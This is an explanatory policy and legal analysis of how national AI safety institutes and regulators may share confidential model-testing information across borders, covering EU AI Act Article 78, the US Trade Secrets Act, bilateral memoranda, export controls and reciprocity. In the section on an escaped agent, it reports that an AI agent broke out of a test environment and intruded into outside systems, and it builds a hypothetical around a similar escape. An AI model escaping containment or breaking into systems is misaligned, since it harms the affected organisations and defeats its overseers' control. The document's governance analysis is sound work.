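# Conditions for sharing confidential AI safety information between countries

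## What national AI safety bodies hold and share

National AI safety bodies are government institutes and offices that test advanced AI models or supervise the companies that develop them. The UK launched the first in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and several others followed. These bodies hold confidential safety information, which is non-public material about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, how well its developer secures it, and what has gone wrong with it. Some of this material comes from developers and some from the bodies' own tests. Other governments want some of it because people in nearly every country use the same few models, and very few countries can examine one before its release.

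Before sending confidential material abroad, an official body needs a legal gateway, which is a rule that permits it to share material it would otherwise have to withhold. It may also require reciprocity, meaning that the receiving side gives something equivalent in return, or is able and willing to. It may also require comparable legislation in the receiving country, which can mean either that the country's law protects confidential material about as well as the sender's does, or that it regulates AI developers in a similar way. A government makes an equivalence finding when it formally decides that another jurisdiction's protection meets its own standard.

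Most of these conditions guard against the same few risks. A court or legislature in the receiving country may order the material's release (compelled disclosure). A journalist or competitor may request it under a freedom of information law. The recipient may also pass it to another ministry or a third country (onward disclosure). Intelligence services have long relied on originator control, the rule that the original supplier decides who else may see the material and for what use. Governments have written few such rules for AI. Most of the precedents come from antitrust authorities, bank supervisors, tax offices and medicines regulators, which have had such rules for decades.

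### Testers and regulators

The bodies differ most in what they can require developers to do. The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and fine it if it refuses. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep material they receive in this way confidential.

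Most of the others only test and advise. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and evaluates frontier models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's mandate as developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry with voluntary standards. The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research, joins foreign partners in tests and issues guidance. Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026.

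### The material and where it comes from

Results of tests done before a model's release are among the most sensitive things a body holds. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in such tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Until the developer fixes a vulnerability, a description of it can show others how to exploit it. Results from after release are less useful to a competitor, but bodies still withhold some of them. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2025 exercise, names the two models tested, both of which anyone could download, but gives their scores under "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which.

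Test methods can be as dangerous as results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of question-and-answer sets on how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators need these sets to measure a model's knowledge of those subjects, but cannot safely publish them. The same is true of records of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Harmless test questions also need some secrecy. Once they are public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers.

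Incident reports include accounts of break-ins at AI companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a detailed account of a break-in could expose a developer's weak points and make its models easier to steal. Security details can be sensitive even when there has been no incident. For example, a description of how a company stores its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would interest anyone planning to steal them.

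Model access is a permission rather than a document. With limited access, an institute's staff can send questions to an unreleased model and read the answers. With deeper access, they can inspect its weights and internal workings, which allows better tests but also creates more ways to copy or tamper with the model.

Developers supply all this information to a body either because a statute requires it or by voluntary agreement. Canada's institute, for example, has a voluntary memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the institute.

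A developer's trust matters more when it shares information voluntarily, because it can stop if it feels betrayed. Thurnherr expects companies to withhold information from an institute that handles it carelessly or spreads it too widely, and adds that an institute without powers to compel disclosure may not know what to ask for. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that, even before any leak, companies may be less willing to sign testing agreements if they know the results will be passed on. Regulators face less of this risk because a hostile company cannot stop supplying information altogether, though it can still provide the bare minimum and contest every request. Thurnherr accepts that good relations would lose some of their strategic value if the UK and US institutes gained powers to compel.

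These arguments from incentives seem right, but the interruption to UK AISI's access had a different cause. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

### Leaks and missed warnings

Any condition on sharing has to balance the risk that a body sends material that leaks and helps an attacker or a rival against the risk that it withholds a warning from a country in danger.

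Leaked test methods and results can both do harm. Tests for dangerous abilities depend on techniques for drawing those abilities out of a model, and Thurnherr notes that a malicious actor could use the same techniques. Results alone may help a competitor by showing which lines of research succeed. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given document. With nine recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. A condition that halves each recipient's chance of leaking lowers this to roughly 9%. A condition that excludes about half of the recipients has a similar effect, but the excluded countries do not receive the document.

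Countries can miss warnings they need when safety institutes don't share their findings. For example, an institute might discover, a month before a new model's release, that the model can break into a type of hospital software. Its own country hardly uses the software, but another country's hospitals depend on it. If the institute doesn't share the finding, the second country learns of the problem only when the attacks begin. Adan, Guest and Araujo argue more generally that sharing results would keep all institutes informed, even if only some can test models directly, and would avoid duplicated work.

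A leak is easier to notice than a failure to pass on a warning, which probably skews decisions. A developer whose secrets leak has someone to blame, while a government that wasn't warned may never find out that there was a warning to share. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill will therefore tend to withhold information, perhaps more than the harms justify. As a compromise, it can sort its material by risk and send a less detailed version, but the recipient can do less with a warning that has less detail.

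### The bilateral memoranda

Governments have mostly dealt with information sharing in pairs, and in fairly general language. The UK and the US signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a public summary of its key elements, not the full text. The two countries' AI safety institutes intend to build a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The minister responsible repeated that wording to Parliament two weeks later, in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

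The word "contracts" matters because, if UK AISI has promised a developer to keep its test results confidential, the memorandum does not permit it to send them to Washington. The rest of the summary does not cover confidentiality or whether the memorandum is binding. The summary mostly uses the verb "intend", which governments tend to use for political commitments and avoid in treaties. The scope is also a little unclear, because UK AISI's notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, lists shared model access among the things the two sides agreed to, but the government's summary does not mention it.

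Less is public about the memorandum that the UK and Australia signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes agreed to share research findings and information on frontier AI capabilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research and support for the wider international network. Neither document addresses confidentiality or legal force.

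The source for actual terms is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), a complete text dated 5 March 2026. It expressly creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The two countries settle disputes by consultation and may not take them to any court or tribunal.

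The memorandum's confidentiality clause is weak. Each side "is expected" to keep the other's material confidential, subject to its own laws, regulations and policies, so a public-records law in the receiving country prevails over the memorandum. A side that intends to disclose the material will "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the supplier and will tell the third party that the material is confidential, but the supplier cannot veto the disclosure. No clause restricts how the recipient may use the material, and none extends the duty of confidence beyond the end of the memorandum, which either side can terminate with six months' notice.

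The memorandum also gives no authority to share classified material. The departments can still share test methods and ordinary findings, but a finding that a model can help attack a power grid may well be classified, and would then have to be shared another way. The departments may tighten the terms for particular exchanges through separate arrangements, and they mention non-disclosure agreements as a possible tool where intellectual property is at stake.

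On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to improve their information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Its channels already have vetted staff, secure networks and established practices for who may see what, so the two governments do not have to create these for AI. The announcement does not define sensitive reporting or specify whether the commitments are legally binding. It also does not specify whether a developer must agree before its material enters an intelligence channel.

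Adan and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 2024, that methods for testing national security risks might be shared only with institutes whose countries already share intelligence and have suitable security. The drawback is that sharing only within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, for example, would include the AI safety bodies of Australia, Canada, the UK and the US but leave out those of France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

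### The international network and its joint tests

All ten of those bodies belong to one forum, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits its published work, which is about how to test models well. In early 2026 the members still listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question, as UK AISI reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

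They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers setting objectives, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and running the tests. The question of sharing went to the Canadian institute, which proposed in a blog post different levels of detail for the public, for trusted actors such as governments, and for the developer concerned. The post named the network's members among those who could receive jailbreak methods over a secure connection. This is one member's proposal, and it sets no terms for what recipients must do with the material.

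The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore; the other members' roles are undocumented |
| Languages, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK |
| AI agents, July 2025 | One closed model and one open model, names withheld | The same nine, with Singapore and the UK each leading a strand |

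These exercises seem to have needed very little confidential material. The three named models are all open, so anyone can download and run them, and NIST presented the pilot as a way to explore methodological questions. For the language exercise, participants translated 699 English prompts from existing datasets into nine languages. Singapore's institute put the datasets on an open-source testing platform.

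The agent exercise went further by including a closed model, whose developer does not release the weights. An agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of them, the rest came from public datasets, and all the tools were simulated. The closed model's identity is the clearest piece of protected information in that strand. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the model was already on sale. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran tests in a separate cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

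Taking part did not mean getting access to the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests too. For Canada and Kenya there is no record of either running a model in any exercise; they translated, annotated and analysed, and Kenya wrote new tasks. The documents do not reveal whether the two chose that role. The study also records the US as absent from the agent exercise. (It counts a cybersecurity strand as part of the 2025 language exercise, which may be why it includes the US there while Vij and colleagues do not.)

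The members have practised agreeing on methods and dividing up work, mostly on models open to everyone. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one. None of the three exercises is known to have required one government to trust another with an unreleased model.

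## When a body is legally free to send confidential material abroad

Officials who hold confidential safety information have a duty not to disclose it, which can come from a statute, a contract with the developer or the general law on confidences. This duty arises under the sender's own legal system, so nothing about the partner country can remove it. An official who sends a developer's trade secrets abroad without a legal gateway breaks the law at home, even if the receiving country has strict secrecy laws and a spotless record.

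EU and US law bar officials from disclosing confidential material unless a rule, called a gateway, permits it. The UK institute has no statute of its own, so it is free to share by default, though contracts and duties of confidence remove much of that freedom. A body can refuse to share even when a gateway permits it.

### The EU's gateway

The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act. *Recital 167*, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, lists the interests this duty protects, including trade secrets, intellectual property, national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and the effective enforcement of the Act. A developer's consent is therefore not always enough to allow disclosure, because a developer can agree to reveal its own trade secrets but cannot give up a government's interest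 in security or in an unfinished investigation.

Much of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning products, while the AI Office works largely on the general-purpose models underneath them. Article 78 covers information on models too, as two cross-references make clear. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request. Paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Article 53* applies Article 78 to anything officials obtain this way, including trade secrets. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Paragraph 3 of *Article 55, EU AI Act* repeats the confidentiality rule almost word for word. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under other articles, and the general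 duty in Article 78 covers what it learns.

Article 78(5) lets the Commission, and therefore the AI Office, exchange confidential information with foreign authorities, subject to several conditions.

The Act allows the exchange only "where necessary". It does not define this term or specify whether the need must be the EU's or the partner's. EU courts generally treat a measure as necessary only if a milder one would not achieve the same aim. On that approach, the AI Office could not send a full report if a summary without trade secrets would be enough.

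The exchange must also be "in accordance with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements". This seems to mean that the Commission must comply with any agreements that exist, and that a country without a trade agreement could still qualify. Among the relevant agreements, several recent ones limit when a government may demand a company's source code, and the EU's trade agreement with the UK provides for exchanging information about dangerous products.

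Only "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, can receive the material. Companies and universities do not qualify, and a secretariat for the international network of institutes probably would not either.

Before sending confidential material, the Commission must have "concluded bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements" with the recipient, so a promise of secrecy in the covering email would probably not be enough. An arrangement can be less formal than a treaty, and a multilateral one could cover several members of the network at once.

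The arrangement must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". Whatever level counts as adequate, a guarantee is already a demanding standard. The Australia–Canada memorandum would have trouble meeting it because its confidentiality clause is weak.

The AI Act's drafters probably included the conditions on necessity and adequacy deliberately. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, apparently the model for this clause, has a nearly identical one on foreign regulators but without those conditions.

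No arrangement under Article 78(5) seems to have become public. The nearest candidate is an administrative arrangement the EU signed with Singapore in November 2024. It covers information exchange and joint testing of general-purpose models by the AI Office and Singapore's institute, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). The announcement does not mention confidentiality. The two sides can exchange methods and public results without confidentiality terms, but an arrangement that only provides for exchanging information does not meet the Act's condition.

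*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not loosen the gateway, because it left Article 78 and both cross-references unchanged. It added a new limit on how the AI Office uses some of its information, which matters in the example below.

### A report on an escaped agent

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for AI software. According to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

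Suppose another developer's agent escapes in a similar way, and the developer reports it to the AI Office before anything is public. The report describes the flaw in the test environment, how the agent got out and what an unreleased model can do. The UK institute is due to test a model from the same developer a week later, in an environment that may have the same flaw. The AI Office considers sending the report to the institute.

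A body's freedom to send a report abroad depends partly on how it got the report. The simplest case is a serious-incident report under Article 55, to which Article 78 applies directly. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an escape that the developer caught quickly may not qualify. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for a first report on these within five days.

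It is also unclear whether the Act covers escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that this excludes such incidents, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. If they are right, the developer's report is voluntary. The AI Office would probably still have to keep the report confidential, because Article 78 covers information that officials obtain in carrying out their tasks.

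The AI Office might instead learn of the escape while investigating a product. Under the July 2026 amendments, it alone supervises many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The European Union regulation allows it to use information from these investigations "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Asking the UK institute to help work out what the agent did would arguably serve the AI Act's purpose. Sending the report so that the institute can protect its own tests is harder to justify on that basis. A recital to the same regulation suggests a strict reading, because it allows officials to reuse information between the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms only if the company agrees. If the EU requires consent for reuse between two of its own laws, it probably did not intend to allow unrestricted reuse abroad.

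If the report came in under Article 55, this extra limit does not apply. The necessity condition is easy to meet for the flaw in the test environment, since the institute is about to run a similar test, but much harder to meet for the pages on the unreleased model's other abilities. The AI Office would have to cut the report down before sending it.

The lack of a confidentiality arrangement is the bigger obstacle. The EU and the UK have an agreement on protecting classified information, concluded alongside their trade agreement, and the Commission could perhaps classify the report and send it under those rules. That would make sense for a report whose disclosure would endanger security, but most developers' reports are only commercially sensitive. Classification would also keep the report from engineers at the institute who lack clearance, and they may be the people who need it. It is also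 unclear whether an agreement about classified material counts as a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5).

As things stand, the AI Office probably cannot send the full report, but it has other options. It can ask the developer to send the report to London itself, which avoids Article 78 altogether. It can ask for the developer's consent, which deals with the trade secrets but not with any security interest or open investigation. Or it can write a short warning that contains nothing confidential, for example that a common setting in a certain type of test environment is unsafe.

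Article 78(4) gives the warning some support, because it preserves officials' existing rights to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. But it does not seem to permit sending the whole report. The paragraph preserves rights that come from elsewhere, and if it allowed confidential exchanges with any country, the conditions in the next paragraph would have no purpose.

*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the AI Office and the UK institute, suggests that consistent information-sharing channels would help with incident reporting. Such a channel could carry shared definitions and short warnings today. The two sides would have to agree confidentiality terms for full reports before the next incident, since officials cannot negotiate them in the few days that a warning stays useful.

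### Whether a testing institute counts as a regulator

Even with an arrangement in place, the UK institute might not qualify as a recipient, because Article 78(5) mentions only regulatory authorities. The Act does not define that term, and no court seems to have ruled on its meaning.

The ordinary meaning of "regulator" counts against the institute, because a regulator makes or enforces rules, while the institute tests models by agreement with their developers. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and Article 78(5) is an exception to a duty of confidence. The restriction also has a practical reason, since regulators usually work under statutes that punish staff for leaks, while a testing institute may have only its contracts and civil service rules.

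On the other side, the institute does much the same technical work as the AI Office when it evaluates a model. The confidentiality arrangement through which the Act protects the material can also bind a testing institute as well as a regulator. A strict reading would leave the AI Office with hardly any foreign bodies to share confidential information with about general-purpose models, because the British, American and Canadian institutes all lack regulatory powers. It seems odd for a provision on sharing information about models to exclude most of the foreign bodies that test them.

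This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Article 78 covers the whole Act, including AI in medical devices, cars and toys. Those products have regulators nearly everywhere, so the gateway would still have plenty of uses if it excluded every AI institute. The strict reading therefore seems more likely to hold, although the Commission could defend the other one.

The Commission could reduce the risk by choosing a different counterpart. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has some regulatory powers, for example over high-risk suppliers to telecoms networks. An arrangement with the department could name the institute as the part that handles the material. The Commission could instead deal with an established regulator such as Ofcom, which supervises online platforms, but Ofcom would need permission to pass the report to the institute.

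### The US Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". This includes trade secrets and anything that relates to a company's processes or operations. Offenders can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and they must lose their jobs.

The Trade Secrets Act covers what an official learns from an examination as well as what a company hands over. If CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds a way around its safeguards, the finding probably relates to the developer's processes, even though government staff produced it. Test questions that CAISI wrote itself do not reveal any company's secrets, so the Act would not prevent CAISI from sharing them with the UK government.

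Whether a body may disclose then depends on what counts as authorization by law. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the car maker sued to stop the government releasing reports on its workforce. The Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make that kind of regulation. The general statute that lets departments manage their own records did not give that power. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although it can ask a court to review the agency's decision to disclose. By the same reasoning, a non-binding memorandum with a foreign institute would not authorize disclosure, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

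Congress has authorized other agencies, including the competition and securities regulators, to share confidential information with their foreign counterparts. CAISI has no comparable authority, so in practice it relies on the developer's consent. Consent works better in the US than in the EU because the Trade Secrets Act mainly protects companies' secrets, which the companies can agree to share.

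CAISI's ability to share therefore depends on its agreements with developers. NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST also said it planned to work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the companies. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers took part willingly in both cases, so the tests show that sharing can work with consent, but not what CAISI could send if a developer objected.

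NIST has not published the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they allow CAISI to share results with other foreign bodies or only with the UK. NIST often works with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which are governed by a statute that forbids officials from disclosing a partner's trade secrets. If CAISI's agreements take that form, a vague clause about international cooperation would be a poor basis for sending anything sensitive.

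### Bills in Congress and state laws

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the federal government far more material to share. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had occurred. Such incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, so an escape like OpenAI's would probably count. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

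The bill contains no provision on passing any of this to a foreign government, though it does name domestic recipients. State attorneys general may opt in to receive incident reports, and the US Attorney General can obtain the full reports of the licensed private organizations that would assess the largest developers. Congress and the president would get an annual report with anonymized totals. Within the government, the Under Secretary must restrict access to incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", which is unlikely to include a British official.

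The bill does not mention foreign governments, so it neither forbids nor permits sharing with them. The Trade Secrets Act would then govern the sharing, and it requires authorization. The Under Secretary might try to provide that authorization by regulation. But the bill's rulemaking power over reports covers their format, redactions and transmission to the states, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. After *Chrysler*, a court would probably want more specific authority.

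The missing provision could also cause trouble for the Under Secretary as a recipient. The official would license assessors and set minimum requirements for developers, and so would clearly be the kind of regulator that Article 78(5) covers. The EU could then send reports to Washington under a suitable arrangement, but Washington would still need the developer's consent to send the same kind of report back.

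Members of Congress have since put forward three more proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026, so they do not change what CAISI can send today.

California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office and the state attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments, and courts often treat such lists as complete. California could still send a report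 to the federal government, where the Trade Secrets Act would apply to it.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 named two state bodies as recipients, the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The governor then negotiated changes that put an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which is also a state body.

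The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 among those the bill would displace. Developers would report to the federal government, and states could opt in to receive copies. A foreign government seeking the reports would then depend even more on whether federal law allowed the federal government to share them.

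### The UK institute as a sender

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statute that sets out its powers or duties. A department can generally do what a private person could do, including making contracts and exchanging information, unless a law prevents it. The institute therefore does not need an equivalent of Article 78(5). Parliament has not imposed a special secrecy duty on its staff, and the ordinary official secrecy law that applies to them allows disclosures made in accordance with their duties.

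The main restrictions come from the institute's contract with the developer, which can forbid the institute to share test results, allow it to share them with named partners, or require the developer's approval each time. The UK–US memorandum leaves these terms in force, as its reference to "contracts" shows. If the institute breaks them, the developer can ask a court for an injunction or damages.

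The law of confidence applies even where the contract has a gap or there is no contract. Under the standard test, from *Coco v AN Clark* (1969), the information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's harm. A developer that lets the institute examine an unreleased model will easily meet the first two requirements. If the institute then sends the results abroad without permission, the developer has a good claim.

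A body can defend a disclosure on the ground that it serves the public interest. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist had examined a dangerous patient for the patient's own lawyers and sent his report to the hospital and the Home Office against the patient's wishes. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so, because the risk to the public was real and he had told only the responsible authorities. An institute that warned a foreign government of an imminent attack could make a similar argument. Its case would be weaker if it sent the full test results when a short warning would have been enough, or if it shared them only to maintain good relations with a partner.

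The UK institute is therefore probably the freest of the three to send confidential material abroad, provided it writes its contracts well. It can agree with a developer in advance that certain findings may go to certain partners, and it then needs no further legal step to send them. But each developer can insist on different terms, so the institute might be free to send Canada one company's results and have to withhold another's more alarming results.

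If Parliament let the institute demand models and documents without developers' permission, the institute would lose some of its freedom to share what it obtained. English courts generally hold that officials who obtain information by compulsion may use it only for the purposes for which Parliament gave them the power. Parliament would therefore probably also have to write a statutory gateway allowing the institute to send the results abroad.

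### Export controls

A sender that has both a legal gateway and the developer's consent may still need an export licence. Confidentiality law protects whoever owns or supplied the information, but governments use export controls to keep certain technology from foreign recipients, even when its owner agrees to share it. A confidentiality agreement with the recipient does not remove the need for a licence.

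In the US, the Commerce Department runs the main export control system. Its rules cover software and technical information as well as goods, and showing technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Sharing such information with a British researcher visiting CAISI can therefore raise the same issue as emailing it to London. The rules exclude most published information, so sharing open models and public test results causes few problems.

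Export controls on AI models have changed quickly. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

An order restricting access to a model can affect foreign safety institutes more than a control on its weights does. An institute that sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the weights, and under the usual US approach it has probably not received an export of the model. If the government restricts access, even this limited form of testing needs the government's permission. Anthropic could not give that permission, even if it trusted the institute, and neither could CAISI unless the order allowed it to.

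A test result stating that a model can find flaws in hospital software does not give the reader the model, and it may contain no controlled technical information. A detailed account of how the developer drew out that ability might contain some. A sender would have to check each document, and the most useful parts of a report are likely to be the hardest to clear.

US controls can also apply to material after it leaves the country. Even if the UK institute lawfully receives controlled American technology, it may need US permission again before passing it to Japan. The US rules contain exceptions for some transfers by US agencies and some to the agencies of cooperating governments, so exchanges between institutes may be easier to approve than sales. The UK and the EU have their own export controls, which a sender there would also have to check.

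The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, might limit future orders of this kind. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including for particular categories of people, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, even the president, to restrict a model on that ground. Each final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. An export order based on other grounds, such as keeping a technical lead over rivals, would apparently not be subject to these limits.

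The bill's definition of deployment also excludes giving a third party access mainly to evaluate a model. An emergency order that restricted only deployment would therefore leave a foreign institute free to continue testing. The Secretary could still write a broader order, because the power also covers development and a company's internal use.

The government can also interrupt access without a formal order, as the White House reportedly did to the UK institute in September 2026. A licence or a gateway would not have helped, because the developers had no duty to provide the models.

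## What reciprocity can require

Officials who are free to send a report abroad can still ask what their side will get in return. They usually call this reciprocity, a word that covers at least four different demands. A partner can meet one and fail another, so a promise to share "on a reciprocal basis" is unclear until someone specifies which demand applies.

### Four meanings

Suppose country A tests many advanced models and sends country B twenty confidential reports a year. B has a small institute and no leading developer, so it can send back only one. But B's engineers are very good at testing models in languages that A's staff cannot read, and B offers to lend A two of these engineers.

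| What A might mean by reciprocity | What B must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of information | Send about as many reports as it receives | B fails, with one report against twenty |
| Help of comparable scope | Give the same kinds of help when A asks | B passes if it is willing and has the legal power |
| Equal legal protection | Guard A's reports as well as A's law guards B's | Depends on B's law, whatever the number of reports |
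| A return of another kind | Give something else that A values, such as skill or staff | B passes if A wants the engineers |

Counting reports is the easiest test to apply and probably the worst. B's one report might describe a flaw in a model that all of A's banks use, while half of A's twenty might be routine. A count also rewards padding, since B could split its report into five. Governments do not always want balance, either. For example, some partners send tax data without receiving any.

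Reciprocity can require that B be able and willing to give A help of comparable scope if asked, even if A never asks. B's legal powers matter more than its size. If A can order a developer to hand over documents for B but B has no power to do the same for A, B cannot offer comparable help, however willing it is.

Equal legal protection is reciprocity only in a loose sense, because country B gives country A nothing except care with A's own documents. Lending staff does give A something in return, but its value isn't fixed. A must decide whether two engineers are worth nineteen reports, and it may decide differently next year, once it has trained its own engineers.

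### The 1994 antitrust act

AI rules do not yet go into this much detail. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, for example, does not mention reciprocity. The fullest statutory model is an American antitrust law, the *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994*. Before it passed, American officials often needed evidence held abroad, but the treaties they could use to request it typically covered only criminal cases. US secrecy rules also kept the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from showing confidential files to foreign authorities.

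The act lifts those secrecy rules for evidence that the two agencies send under an "antitrust mutual assistance agreement". The agreement can be a simple memorandum of understanding, but it must contain several promises.

The foreign authority must promise assistance "comparable in scope" to what it receives. An authority with five cases a year can therefore qualify as well as one with five hundred. But the American agencies can open an investigation solely to help a partner, even if the conduct breaks no American law, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order a witness to testify. A partner without similar powers would presumably struggle to promise as much. The agencies may also accept reimbursement, so a partner that asks for far more help than it gives can make up part of the difference in money.

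The partner's laws must keep the evidence secure and protect it at least as well as American law would. Congress requires the agreement to support this by citing and describing both countries' confidentiality laws, including the penalties for breaking them.

The partner may use the evidence only to enforce the antitrust laws involved. It can request another use if that use is essential to a significant law enforcement objective, but the American agency must first agree in writing. Before consenting, the agency must determine that the evidence is not readily available elsewhere and that any additional body that would see it can keep it confidential.

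At the end of the case, the partner must return the evidence and every copy it holds. This made sense for paper documents. An AI institute could send back a description of a jailbreak and delete its files, but its engineers would still know how the jailbreak worked.

The agreement must also provide for termination if there is a leak and the partner fails either to limit the harm or to prevent a repeat. The partner must promptly report any leak to the American agency, which must then tell whoever supplied the evidence. Companies have less protection before a transfer, because the 1994 act does not require the agencies to warn them that their documents are going abroad.

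Even after signing an agreement, American officials must determine for each request that the partner will keep its promises, that it can protect the particular evidence, and that sending it is consistent with the US public interest. They must consider whether the foreign state has a proprietary interest that could benefit, such as ownership of a competitor of the company under investigation. Courts cannot review these determinations. A similar rule for AI could complicate sharing even between close allies. The British government, for example, is putting £500 million directly into UK AI firms, as a minister told the House of Lords in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

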